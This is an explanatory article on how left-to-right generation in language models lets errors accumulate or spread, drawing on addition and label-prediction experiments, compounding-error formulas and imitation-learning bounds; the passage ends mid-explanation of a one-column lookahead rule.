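# How left-to-right generation lets early errors spread, and what arithmetic and classification experiments show

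## How a left-to-right model writes, and four ways its order can cause errors

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next after a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most of these models write in a fixed order, from start to end. The model produces the first piece of the answer, adds it to the text so far, computes the next piece from the longer text, and repeats this until it produces an end marker. Engineers call such a model *autoregressive* because its own earlier output becomes part of its next input. An early mistake therefore stays in the input of every later step, and researchers have argued for more than ten years about how much harm it does.

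The pieces are called *tokens*, and engineers choose their size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Baby needs a new pair of shoes", which is seven tokens for a model that reads words and 30 for one that reads characters. Models also split numbers differently. Meta's Llama-3 writes 402 as a single token, while Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B write 4, then 0, then 2.

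### One token at a time

Choosing a whole answer at once would mean comparing every possible text, and there are far too many. The chain rule of probability breaks the job into steps. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it reads

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The probability of "deep learning is fun" equals the probability that a text starts with "deep", times the probability of "learning" after "deep", times that of "is" after "deep learning", times that of "fun" after the first three words. If there is a question to answer, it stands to the right of every bar as well. So the model only ever has to supply one kind of number: the probability of the next token given the *prefix*, meaning everything already written.

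The rule is exact and holds for any order, so one could just as well start from "fun" and work backwards. The textbook uses reading order for practical reasons, one of them being that a neighbouring word is easier to predict than a distant one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, study models that start from blanks and can fill positions in any order. If such a model computes every probability exactly right and writes one token at a time, the order does not affect how often it produces each text. When the probabilities are off, the order does affect this, because an early error changes the prefix for everything after it. Left-to-right writing is therefore harmless in a perfect model, but all real models are imperfect.

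At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding can miss the text with the highest probability under the model, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding writes A and ends up with a text of probability 0.30, but the best text that starts with B has probability 0.36. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, finds the better text in some of these cases but runs more slowly.

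In both greedy decoding and sampling, the model adds each chosen token to the prefix and does not revise it. As Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) write in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, "future samples can have no influence on the past". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, since an early local error may spread through the rest of the reasoning.

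The model cannot erase a token, but it can correct a mistake in later text, as in "the answer is 302; no, with the carry it is 402". Chatbots that write out their working before the answer have plenty of room for this. A bare answer leaves no room for correction, so it better shows the effect of left-to-right order by itself. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on long addition with prompts that ended "Write just the answer", though a reasoning model such as GPT-5 may still produce hidden working first.

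### Correct text in training, the model's own text in use

At each position in a training text, the training program supplies the correct prefix, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of the actual next token. Suppose the training answer is 402 and the model puts most of its probability on 3 for the first digit. The adjustment raises the probability of 4, and the model then predicts the second digit from a prefix containing the correct 4, even if it would have written 3 itself. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) credits this method, called *teacher forcing*, to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. When the model is used after training, the prefix consists of its own tokens, some of them possibly wrong, and training may never have included a similar prefix.

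Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in their textbook with a simple model fitted to 1,000 points of a noisy sine wave, which predicts each value from the previous four. The model predicts the next point well to the end of the series when it is given the true values, but when it has to use its own predictions from point 605 on, its output drifts to a flat line within a few steps.

Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch *exposure bias* in a paper posted in 2015 and published in 2016. A few months before it was posted, Bengio and colleagues had described the same problem and proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. At each training step, the model randomly receives either the true previous token or one it generated itself, and the chance of receiving its own token rises as training goes on. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from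 28.8 to 30.6. A model that received only its own tokens throughout training scored 11.2. Part of the gain may have little to do with exposure bias, because using random words in place of the model's own also raised the score, to 29.2.

Ranzato and colleagues found that scheduled sampling is flawed because the training target stays the same when the prefix changes. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write it twice. Their alternative has the model write part of the text on its own, and later all of it, and rewards it based on the score of the finished text.

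Both groups worked with recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots, but the argument about prefixes applies to both designs. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that language models lost some quality when they ran on their own prefixes, but that the loss did not grow as the prefix got longer. The models showed some ability to return to sound text after a distorted start, so it seems a language model need not behave like the sine-wave model.

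### The first digit of 147 + 255

Addition makes the problem of order concrete, because the usual method runs from right to left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, work through 147 + 255 = 402:

- Units: 7 + 5 = 12. Write 2 and pass a 1, the *carry*, to the next column on the left.
- Tens: 4 + 5 = 9, and the carry makes it 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 + 2 = 3, and the carry makes it 4. Write 4.

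A model that writes digit by digit from the left has to write the 4 first. The hundreds digits sum to 3, so the first digit is 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens column carries. A tens sum of 8 or less would never carry and a sum of 10 or more always would, but these tens digits sum to exactly 9, so they carry only if the units do. The correct first digit therefore depends on the units column, whose result the model writes last.

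Longer numbers can increase that distance. A run of columns that each sum to nine forms a *carry chain*, and a carry from the right passes through all of it. For example, 34447 + 25555 is 60002, but 34447 + 25552 is 59999, so changing the last digit of the second number changes every digit of the answer.

A left-to-right model can still get the sum right. All the digits of the question are in the prefix from the start, and Bie and colleagues note that basic arithmetic is generally among the tasks a transformer can in principle solve exactly. But the model has to compute the carry internally before it writes its first token, without any written steps to help. Llama-3 writes 402 as one token, so it produces all three digits together and avoids the problem for numbers of this length.

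If the model misses the carry and writes 3, it may still get the other two digits right and write 302, where the 0 includes the carry from the units. In that case the early error did not spread. The model may instead write 392, which is consistent with the mistaken 3 because the tens digit should be 9 if no carry reached the hundreds. The 3 in the prefix may have made the 9 more likely, or the model may have missed the same carry twice, once for each digit, with the written 3 playing no part. The finished answer is 392 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

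Errors like 302 are common in at least one experiment. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examines models that had to generalize to 20-digit sums. Wrong answers usually had only a few incorrect digits, most often the first two. Almost all the failures came on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row.

### Four effects

Papers on left-to-right generation often treat error accumulation and error propagation as the same thing, and use both terms for other effects as well. Four effects need separate names because each produces different evidence and requires a different experiment.

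*Accumulation* means that more steps give more chances of a mistake, even if no mistake affects another. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating this effect by having models replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. Each replacement depends only on the original letter, so a mistake in one gives no reason for a mistake in the next. Even with independent mistakes, a model that gets 99% of letters right will finish a string of 10 without error about 90% of the time, and a string of 100 only about 37% of the time.

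If errors accumulate, success should fall with length. Bie and colleagues found this pattern in addition, where they gave each chatbot 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew for every model that worked without running code, and the errors on borderline carries looked largely like independent coin tosses. However, Hou and colleagues, who also tested models from 2025, found that success fell faster than independent mistakes would explain in all 19 of their model-task pairings. They infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones.

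That inference needs care because their measure counts an answer as right only if every position is right, so mistakes after the first don't affect the score. If the model writes the answer directly, the steep fall in success must come from steps where everything written so far is correct. For some reason, those steps get harder as the task gets longer. Whole-answer success rates are therefore good evidence about how errors accumulate, but no evidence about whether one mistake causes another.

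*Propagation* means that a mistake at one step raises the chance of mistakes at later steps. For example, a model might read an online comment and write labels for it one after another. If "insult" and "obscene" often appear together in its training data, wrongly writing "insult" makes "obscene" more likely, whatever the comment contains, because "insult" is now in the prefix. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, write that an early wrong label can pull later ones towards frequent combinations and away from the true ones. *Recovery* is the opposite, a return to correct output after a mistake, as in the last two digits of 302.

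If early errors spread, later errors should be more frequent after an earlier error than after a correct step. But these counts can mislead because one hidden fault may cause errors at several positions, as in the 392 example. In an extreme case, adding 555555 and 123456 with the second number shifted one place to the right gives 5679006 instead of 679011, so a single misalignment makes most of the digits wrong. Difficult inputs can also produce several errors. For example, an ambiguous comment may get two wrong labels even though neither caused the other. A cleaner test is to put a wrong token into the prefix by hand, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the later output changes.

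*Premature commitment* arises when the order requires an output before the model has worked out what that output depends on. The first digit of 402 is one case. Bachmann and Nagarajan built another, a map on which several separate roads leave a starting point and only one reaches the goal. The model must list the places along that road in order, beginning at the start. After the first turning, it can look up each place from the one before, but to choose that turning it has to trace the roads to their ends or trace one road back from the goal.

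Premature commitment should produce errors only where an output depends on distant information, whatever the length of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues tested this on five groups of 100 three-digit sums. In the three groups where the tens column settled the carry, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. In the two groups where the tens digits summed to 9, they got it right only 71% to 86% of the time. A model that looks just one column ahead would have to guess in those two groups and would be right about half the time. Mistral and Gemma did better than that, but their errors were concentrated in the same two groups. The sums were equally long in all five groups, so accumulated errors cannot explain the gap. *LatLM* (2026) tries to remove the need to commit early. It describes a model that extends several lines of text at once and can leave a position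 open, because the start of one line may depend on something the model will write only when it finishes the previous line.

The fourth effect, the *training effect of order*, is that the order of the target output changes how easily or quickly a model learns the task. Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on three-digit addition, using the same sums and architecture and varying only the order of the four answer digits (24 orders are possible). The model that wrote from left to right reached 85.09% accuracy, and the one that wrote the units first reached 99.99%. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, which they chose based on when the best order levelled off. The gap is solid evidence that the left-to-right model learned more slowly, but it doesn't show whether more training would have closed it.

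Different learning curves for different target orders are therefore a sign of this effect, but they do not isolate it. Writing the units first also makes each carry available before the digit that needs it, so reversing the target removes premature commitment too. To separate the two effects, one would have to keep a trained model fixed and change only the order in which it writes.

Teacher forcing can link these effects by causing a premature commitment whose error then spreads. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's map, training always supplies the correct first turning, so the model can learn every later place by lookup and gets little training signal for the hard choice at the start. Their models failed even on new maps of the same kind as the training maps. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how, in use, the model gets the unlearned token wrong, continues from a prefix unlike any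 in its training, and may then make further errors.

Many experiments on these effects use arithmetic or label prediction because every output has a known correct value. Researchers also know how the outputs depend on each other. Carries link the digits of a sum, and researchers can count how often two labels occur together in the training data.

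## What the mathematics says about errors in a sequence

Accumulation has a formula, which has become the best-known mathematical argument against left-to-right generation. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that the next token leaves the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

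P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Under this formula, the chance that an answer is entirely correct halves about every 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 700 at 0.1%. At 1%, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being entirely correct.

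Miranda (2026), in the blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and names three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that he called it a strong one in a 2024 interview, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide from September 2025 that adds the words "assuming independence of errors".

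In fact the formula can do without independence. By the chain rule, the probability that all n tokens are right is exactly

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance that token t is wrong given that everything before it is right. This holds however strongly the errors depend on each other because, as with Hou and colleagues' whole-answer scores, mistakes after the first don't count. LeCun's e already has this meaning, since a token can only leave the tree of correct answers if the text was still inside it. So the argument depends on whether that rate stays constant, and on what counts as a correct answer.

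### Does the error rate stay constant?

For success to level off above zero, the rates e₁, e₂, … must shrink so fast that their sum stays finite however long the text gets. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that something like this happens because tokens differ so much. Most tokens finish a phrase or follow from what the text has already settled, and models rarely get them wrong. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on distant context and carry most of the risk. With k key tokens among n, their model is

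P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. They put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%, citing among other work a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context.

The chance of an error-free text then depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the text length, n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than n and may even stop growing, because a book-length argument still needs only a limited number of critical decisions. The table shows the results for different kinds of growth. Each row starts from 45 key tokens in a text of 500 tokens (9%), with an error rate of 1% on key tokens and zero on all others.

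| How key tokens grow | Success at 500 tokens | At 5,000 | At 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 64% | 1% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 64% | 24% | 1% |
| With the logarithm of length | 64% | 54% | 46% |
| Not at all (k stays at 45) | 64% | 64% | 64% |

If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, the probability of a correct sequence still decays exponentially, but more slowly. When key tokens make up 9% of the sequence, the probability is 0.99^(0.09n), or about 0.9991ⁿ, and its half-life is about 770 tokens instead of 69.

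The evidence for slower growth is weak. The 9% is a share of all tokens, and if long texts have the same share as short ones, then k grows in proportion to n. Arbuzov and colleagues write that their framework predicts a small and stable ratio of k to n, which matches the top row of the table. Errors on ordinary tokens also matter, because a rate of one in 10,000 on those alone would bring success at 50,000 tokens below 1%. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark, so their decay curves are conjectures rather than fits to data.

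Taking a majority vote over many sampled answers can raise accuracy even when errors compound uniformly. Independent errors scatter the wrong answers, so the right answer can win the vote even if only 30% of the samples reach it. Arbuzov and colleagues are therefore also wrong to argue that uniformly compounding errors could not produce the 17.9-percentage-point gain from voting on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

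In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) concede that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. They also re-examined the benchmarks on which accuracy falls most steeply and found that it mostly fell with features such as the number of facts to combine, rather than with token count itself. Long addition looks like one of the hard cases because every column needs its own decision.

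For the faster fall in accuracy that they found on repetitive tasks of this kind, Hou and colleagues fitted the law

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the number of positions, β₀ a basic error rate and α the factor by which the effective rate grows with each added position. Setting α to 1 gives back exponential decay. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which sounds harmless, but at α = 1.03 a task of 100 positions has an effective error rate almost 19 times the basic one. The data leave the exact shape open, since three other curves fitted about as well.

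### After a mistake

LeCun's formula gives the probability that no token is wrong. Often what matters more is whether the text is on track when it ends, and for this Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each token a text that is on track slips with probability e, and a text that is off track gets back with probability r. If p is the probability of being on track now, the probability one token later is

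p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

The probability of being on track settles at r / (r + e), where slips and recoveries balance. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, it is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 91%. If the chain starts on track, the probability falls to about this level within about 40 tokens and is still there after 500.

For the same e and 500 tokens, (1 − e)ⁿ gives 0.7%. Both figures are correct, because this one is the chance that no token is wrong and the other is the chance of being on track at the end. The chain with recovery also has only a 0.7% chance of producing 500 tokens without a slip. On average it slips between four and five times and stays off track for ten tokens each time, so it is off track for about 45 of the 500 tokens.

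Which figure to use depends on the task. The bare answer to a sum is wrong if any digit is wrong, so recovering after an error doesn't help. In a worked solution, a slip that the model notices and corrects may not affect the result. One could also count such a solution as part of LeCun's tree of correct answers, in which case the slip never left the tree and e was smaller than a count of wrong tokens would suggest.

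Miranda wants to fit both models to success rates at different lengths, using language models paired with a verifier. A verifier is a program, such as the proof checker Lean, that rejects an invalid step so that the model can try again. The post reports no experimental results, and the recovery rate of 0.1 above is only an illustration. Measuring the actual recovery rate requires experiments that start a model from a wrong prefix.

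*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that a perfect verifier can limit accumulated error by checking the text at intervals and repairing mistakes. Without a verifier, accumulated error has an upper bound if the links between tokens are mostly short, which Majumdar takes to be typical of code, and a lower bound if they run across the whole text, as in creative writing.

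Propagation is the opposite of recovery, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a simple model of it. The failure rate at step t is a base rate q plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier failure rates. Each step therefore raises the next rate by a factor of 1 + c, and

qₜ = q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the failure rate reaches 10% at about step 48. The approximation breaks down before step 100, because the computed probability would exceed one. The paper does not fit q or c to data. Even with this growth, the chance of an error-free answer is still (1 − q)ⁿ, because the error rate stays at q until the first error.

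### Bounds from imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied the same problem more than ten years before ChatGPT appeared. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions, such as a human driver's. Teacher forcing is the same procedure applied to text. The situation is the question plus the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text.

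Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for such a learner worsens with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into. The argument runs as follows:

- Until its first mistake, the learner is only ever in situations that the expert would also have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is therefore at most ε on average.
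- After that mistake, the learner may be in a situation unlike any in its training. In the worst case it gets everything wrong from there on, which makes at most T mistakes.
- Adding this up over T possible places for the first mistake gives at most T × ε × T = T²ε.

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound is 10 mistakes, or about 5 if only the steps that remain after the first mistake are counted. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an expected 4.7 mistakes, so the bound is not far from what can happen. Copying one bit 100 times, each time from the previous copy, gives exactly this expected number. One miscopy makes every later bit wrong until another miscopy flips it back. In Miranda's terms, this is a chain whose recovery rate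 is as low as its error rate, and in a very long string half the bits would be wrong.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε for learners that can recover from mistakes, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert taking all T steps, and the learner then takes them over one at a time. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner would act differently from the expert at that step. This happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u, so after T handovers the cost has risen by at most uTε. If the cost counts departures from the expert's choices, u is 1 and the bound is Tε, which is 0.1 mistakes in the example instead of 10. If it takes five steps to recover from a mistake, the bound is 0.5.

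The comparison is limited because ε means something different in each expression. In T²ε it is the error rate in the expert's situations, and in uTε it is the rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. A low error rate on training text doesn't guarantee a low rate after a mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, a training method that runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data, and trains again. Scheduled sampling has no expert to supply a new target, which is why it can teach a model to write "walk" twice.

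Recovery from an error is also more complete in driving than in text. A car that swerves can return to the middle of its lane, after which the swerve has no further effect, but a wrong token stays in the prefix.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the old bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since a learner can make at most T mistakes in T steps. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic growth with length can disappear under the logarithmic loss, the training objective that language models already use. They analyzed the probability that learner and expert differ anywhere in a sequence, instead of counting errors step by step. The two are in identical situations up to their first difference, so this probability is the same whether one follows the learner or the expert. A guarantee about the expert's sequences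 therefore applies unchanged to the learner's own.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the guarantee does not worsen with length if the score has a fixed range, such as right or wrong for the whole answer. If the score adds up over the steps, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the length T rather than T². Both results assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly and that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner did not fall further behind the expert as the task got longer. Their simplified test on language generation gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

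Neither of the other conditions fits ordinary text well. Human writers continue the same sentence in different ways, and Foster and colleagues prove that for experts who vary this way, the quadratic dependence on length returns in the worst case when the score adds up over steps. Also, probably no model can exactly reproduce the process behind all human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when none can, using a squared distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. Even if the best available model is close, next-token training can pick one about T times further away. Another estimation method avoids this in principle, but it is computationally impractical. Any training objective that adds up a loss for each token has the factor T in the worst case.

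Errors can grow faster outside text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for actions such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, and that longer demonstrations do not help. Tokens are discrete, so this result does not apply directly to text. For language models that chain several skills, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows that any guarantee of whole-chain accuracy based on single-step accuracy must include a factor that depends on the chain's length. One mistake can lead to a state from which the model never produces the correct result.

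### When the order of writing matters

These formulas don't depend on the direction of generation. A model that writes from right to left also makes more mistakes in longer answers and can be misled by its own errors. The effect of order itself is easier to see if we start with a model that makes no errors.

Suppose such a model labels an online comment, and the true probabilities are 0.28 for "insult" alone, 0.40 for "obscene" alone, 0.32 for both and 0 for neither. If the model samples its labels, the order has no effect. For example, it outputs "obscene" alone with probability 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 if it decides on "insult" first, and 0.72 × 0.556 = 0.40 if it decides on "obscene" first.

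With greedy decoding, the order of the labels can change the answer even when every probability is exact. A model that considers "insult" first writes it, because its probability is 0.60. Given "insult", the probability of "obscene" is 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.53, so the model writes that too and ends with both labels, which has probability 0.32. A model that considers "obscene" first writes it, because its probability is 0.72. Given "obscene", the probability of "insult" is only 0.32 / 0.72 = 0.44, so the model leaves it out and ends with "obscene" alone, the most probable result. Swapping the two labels' names gives a case where the other order fails, so neither order is better in general.

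The scoring again determines whether answering with both labels is a failure. If only a completely correct set of labels counts, "obscene" alone is the best answer. If each label counts separately, both labels together are best, with an expected 1.32 correct decisions out of two, compared with 1.12 for "obscene" alone.

With an imperfect model, order can matter under sampling too. In their paper on masked diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over texts, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p(x) / q(x)) over the texts x that p produces. It is zero only if the distributions are the same, and swapping p and q usually changes its value. Their lemma says that for any writing order

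KL(model ‖ data) = the sum over all steps t of the average of KL(model's next token ‖ true next token)

where the average runs over the prefixes that the model itself writes in that order. The proof is short. The chain rule splits both the model's probability and the true probability of a text into one factor per step, so the logarithm of their ratio becomes a sum with one term per step. Averaging each term over the model's own texts gives the result.

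The KL divergence here puts the model first and the data second, which researchers usually call reverse KL. Zhang and colleagues use that name in their proof but refer to forward KL in their remark on the practical consequences. Both directions split up in the same way, but reverse KL measures errors on the prefixes that come up in use, while forward KL averages over correct prefixes, as in teacher forcing.

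The lemma is an exact identity that weights every step equally, so it does not imply that early errors are worse than late ones. An early error changes which prefixes come up later, but the lemma does not determine whether the model does worse on those prefixes, or by how much.

That part comes from an assumption. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the average error at a step is at most

α × (uncertainty of the next token) + λ × (sum of the errors at earlier steps) + a constant

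Here uncertainty means entropy, which is zero when the prefix settles the next token completely. The number α sets how much uncertainty contributes to error, and λ how much earlier errors do. This is the same recursion as in the propagation model with the factor 1 + c. Uncertainty at step t adds α to the error there, and each later step multiplies the running total by 1 + λ, so by the end of a text of T tokens its weight is

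α(1 + λ)^(T−t)

The printed derivation passes through a geometric sum that doesn't equal this expression, but working through the recursion does give it.

With four tokens, α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 3.375, 2.25, 1.5 and 1, so a token with one bit of uncertainty contributes 3.375 to the bound if the model writes it first and 1 if it writes it last. This is the theoretical argument for easy-first order, in which the model always writes the token it is least uncertain about. The argument requires λ to be above zero. Averaged over correct prefixes, the uncertainties add up to the same total in every order, so with λ = 0 the bound is the same too.

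Even with λ above zero, easy-first order only approximates the best order. Suppose three of the four tokens are copies of one coin flip, each with one bit of uncertainty until the model writes one of them, and the fourth is unrelated and has half a bit. Easy-first order starts with the unrelated token, for a total of 0.5 × 3.375 + 1 × 2.25 = 3.94. Starting with one of the copies settles the other two, and leaving the unrelated token for last gives a lower total of 3.375 + 0.5 = 3.88.

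Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption by using a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the ground truth and measuring how far a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, diverged from it during text generation. The larger model's uncertainty predicted the smaller model's error, but the fit explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.26), and earlier errors played a secondary role. The test also differs from the theory by using KL with the larger model first, the reverse of the direction in the lemma, and by replacing the sum of earlier errors with their average.

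With a sum and λ = 0.1, uncertainty in the first of 200 tokens weighs more than 170 million times as much as uncertainty in the last, but with the average it weighs only about 1.6 times as much. The experiment therefore supports a link between uncertainty and error, but gives little support to weights that grow exponentially towards the start of the text.

The bound does not fit arithmetic, where Zhang and colleagues report that writing ten-digit sums from the right helps weaker models. The question fixes every digit of the answer, so the true uncertainty is zero whatever order the digits are written in. KL(model ‖ data) is infinite as soon as the model gives any probability to a wrong digit, because the true probability of that digit is zero. The leading digit is hard because the model is uncertain about a carry it has not yet worked out. This is premature commitment, and it can occur even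 if no error spreads.

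## Where chatbots go wrong in long addition

Bie and colleagues at Google ran their answer-only test on seven systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test had 10,000 sums, 100 at each length up to 100 digits. The grading was lenient. A program removed commas and graded whichever number in the reply was closest to the true sum, so a reply that gave the right number and then a wrong one still counted as correct.

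### Missed carries and shifted numbers

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. To find the first, the *close-carry error*, the program compares the answer with the true sum from the left and stops at the first wrong digit. The error counts as a close carry in two cases:

- The digit is one too small, and the column to its right adds up to exactly 10, including any carry that reaches it.
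- The digit is one too large, and the column to its right adds up to exactly 9.

Both 302 and 392 are close-carry errors for 147 + 255, because the first digit is one too small and the tens column adds up to 10. The label depends only on the first wrong digit, so it gives no information about the later digits.

In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the two numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right by one or more digit places. The program tries shifts of up to ten places in either direction and counts a misalignment if the first six digits of the answer match those of one of the shifted sums. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. If the first wrong digit were random, only about 2% of wrong answers would pass the close-carry test.

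The two patterns, close carries and misalignment, cover 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those from GPT-5 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Close carries make up most of Claude's mistakes, and misalignment makes up most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The patterns rarely overlap. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the close-carry pattern, 8,081 fit only misalignment, and 543 fit both.

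Bie and colleagues measured how far wrong answers were from the correct sum by edit distance, the smallest number of single-digit changes, insertions and deletions needed to correct an answer. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' mistakes formed two clusters, with close-carry errors mostly at small distances and misalignments mostly at large ones.

The small distances are evidence against strong propagation. A missed carry near the start of a 60-digit answer leaves a wrong digit in the prefix for dozens of steps. If that digit made the later ones much less reliable, few of these answers would end up so close to the correct sum. Long sums go wrong more often because they contain more close carries, which is accumulation rather than propagation. A slight rise in the error rate after a mistake could still go unnoticed in such a histogram.

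Misaligning the question's digits in the same way throughout is enough to make about nine in ten of the answer's digits wrong, even if no early error causes later ones. The first misaligned digits may also steer the model towards the same wrong pairing for the rest. The finished answers fit both explanations, and they show that models usually make other errors besides a single consistent shift. Bie and colleagues compared only six digits because models tend to make further errors as they go, which makes long matches unlikely.

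### Fifteen close carries in one sum

To test whether close-carry errors are independent, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, meaning 15 columns that add up to 9 or 10. About one column in five does, so these sums typically have around 75 digits. Suppose the model works from left to right and fails at each close carry with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets exactly i of them right and then fails is

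p(1 − p)^i

The position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, and the chance of getting all 15 close carries right is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is LeCun's formula with close carries in place of tokens. With p = 3%, the model would get 63% of the sums right. It would make its first error at the first close carry in 3% of sums and at the last in 2%.

For each model, the researchers chose the p that reproduced its overall failure rate on these sums, so the formula is tested only on where the first error falls. They excluded sums with other kinds of mistakes. The formula's predictions were often close to the results, and closest for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They were least accurate at the last close carry, where several models failed less often than predicted. This may be because few columns remain to the right of that point, so the carry depends on fewer digits.

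The test supports a constant error rate up to the first mistake. Like a whole-answer score, it can't show whether that mistake leads to later ones, because it doesn't measure anything after it.

The result seems to conflict with that of Hou and colleagues, who found that all four models they tested on long addition lost accuracy faster than they would if mistakes were independent. But the two experiments measured different things. Hou and colleagues put ten sums into each prompt, counted every kind of mistake, and compared answers of different lengths. The failure rate per close carry may well be constant within a 75-digit answer and still be higher than in a 20-digit answer. Misalignments, which the 15-carry test leaves out, could also make accuracy fall faster.

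### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues propose a specific reason why models miss carries. According to their rule, a model that is about to write a digit looks at the next column to the right and no further. Let t be the sum of the digits in that column and m the largest carry that could reach it, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. The rule compares two values, each rounded down:

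t / 10 and (t + m) / 10

A rule that looks only one digit ahead calculates the carry from that digit twice, once assuming it receives no carry and once assuming it receives a carry of 1. If the two results match, the rule uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, which gives a carry of 1 both times, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, they sum to 9, which gives a carry of 0 or 1, so the rule picks 3 or 4 at random as the first digit.

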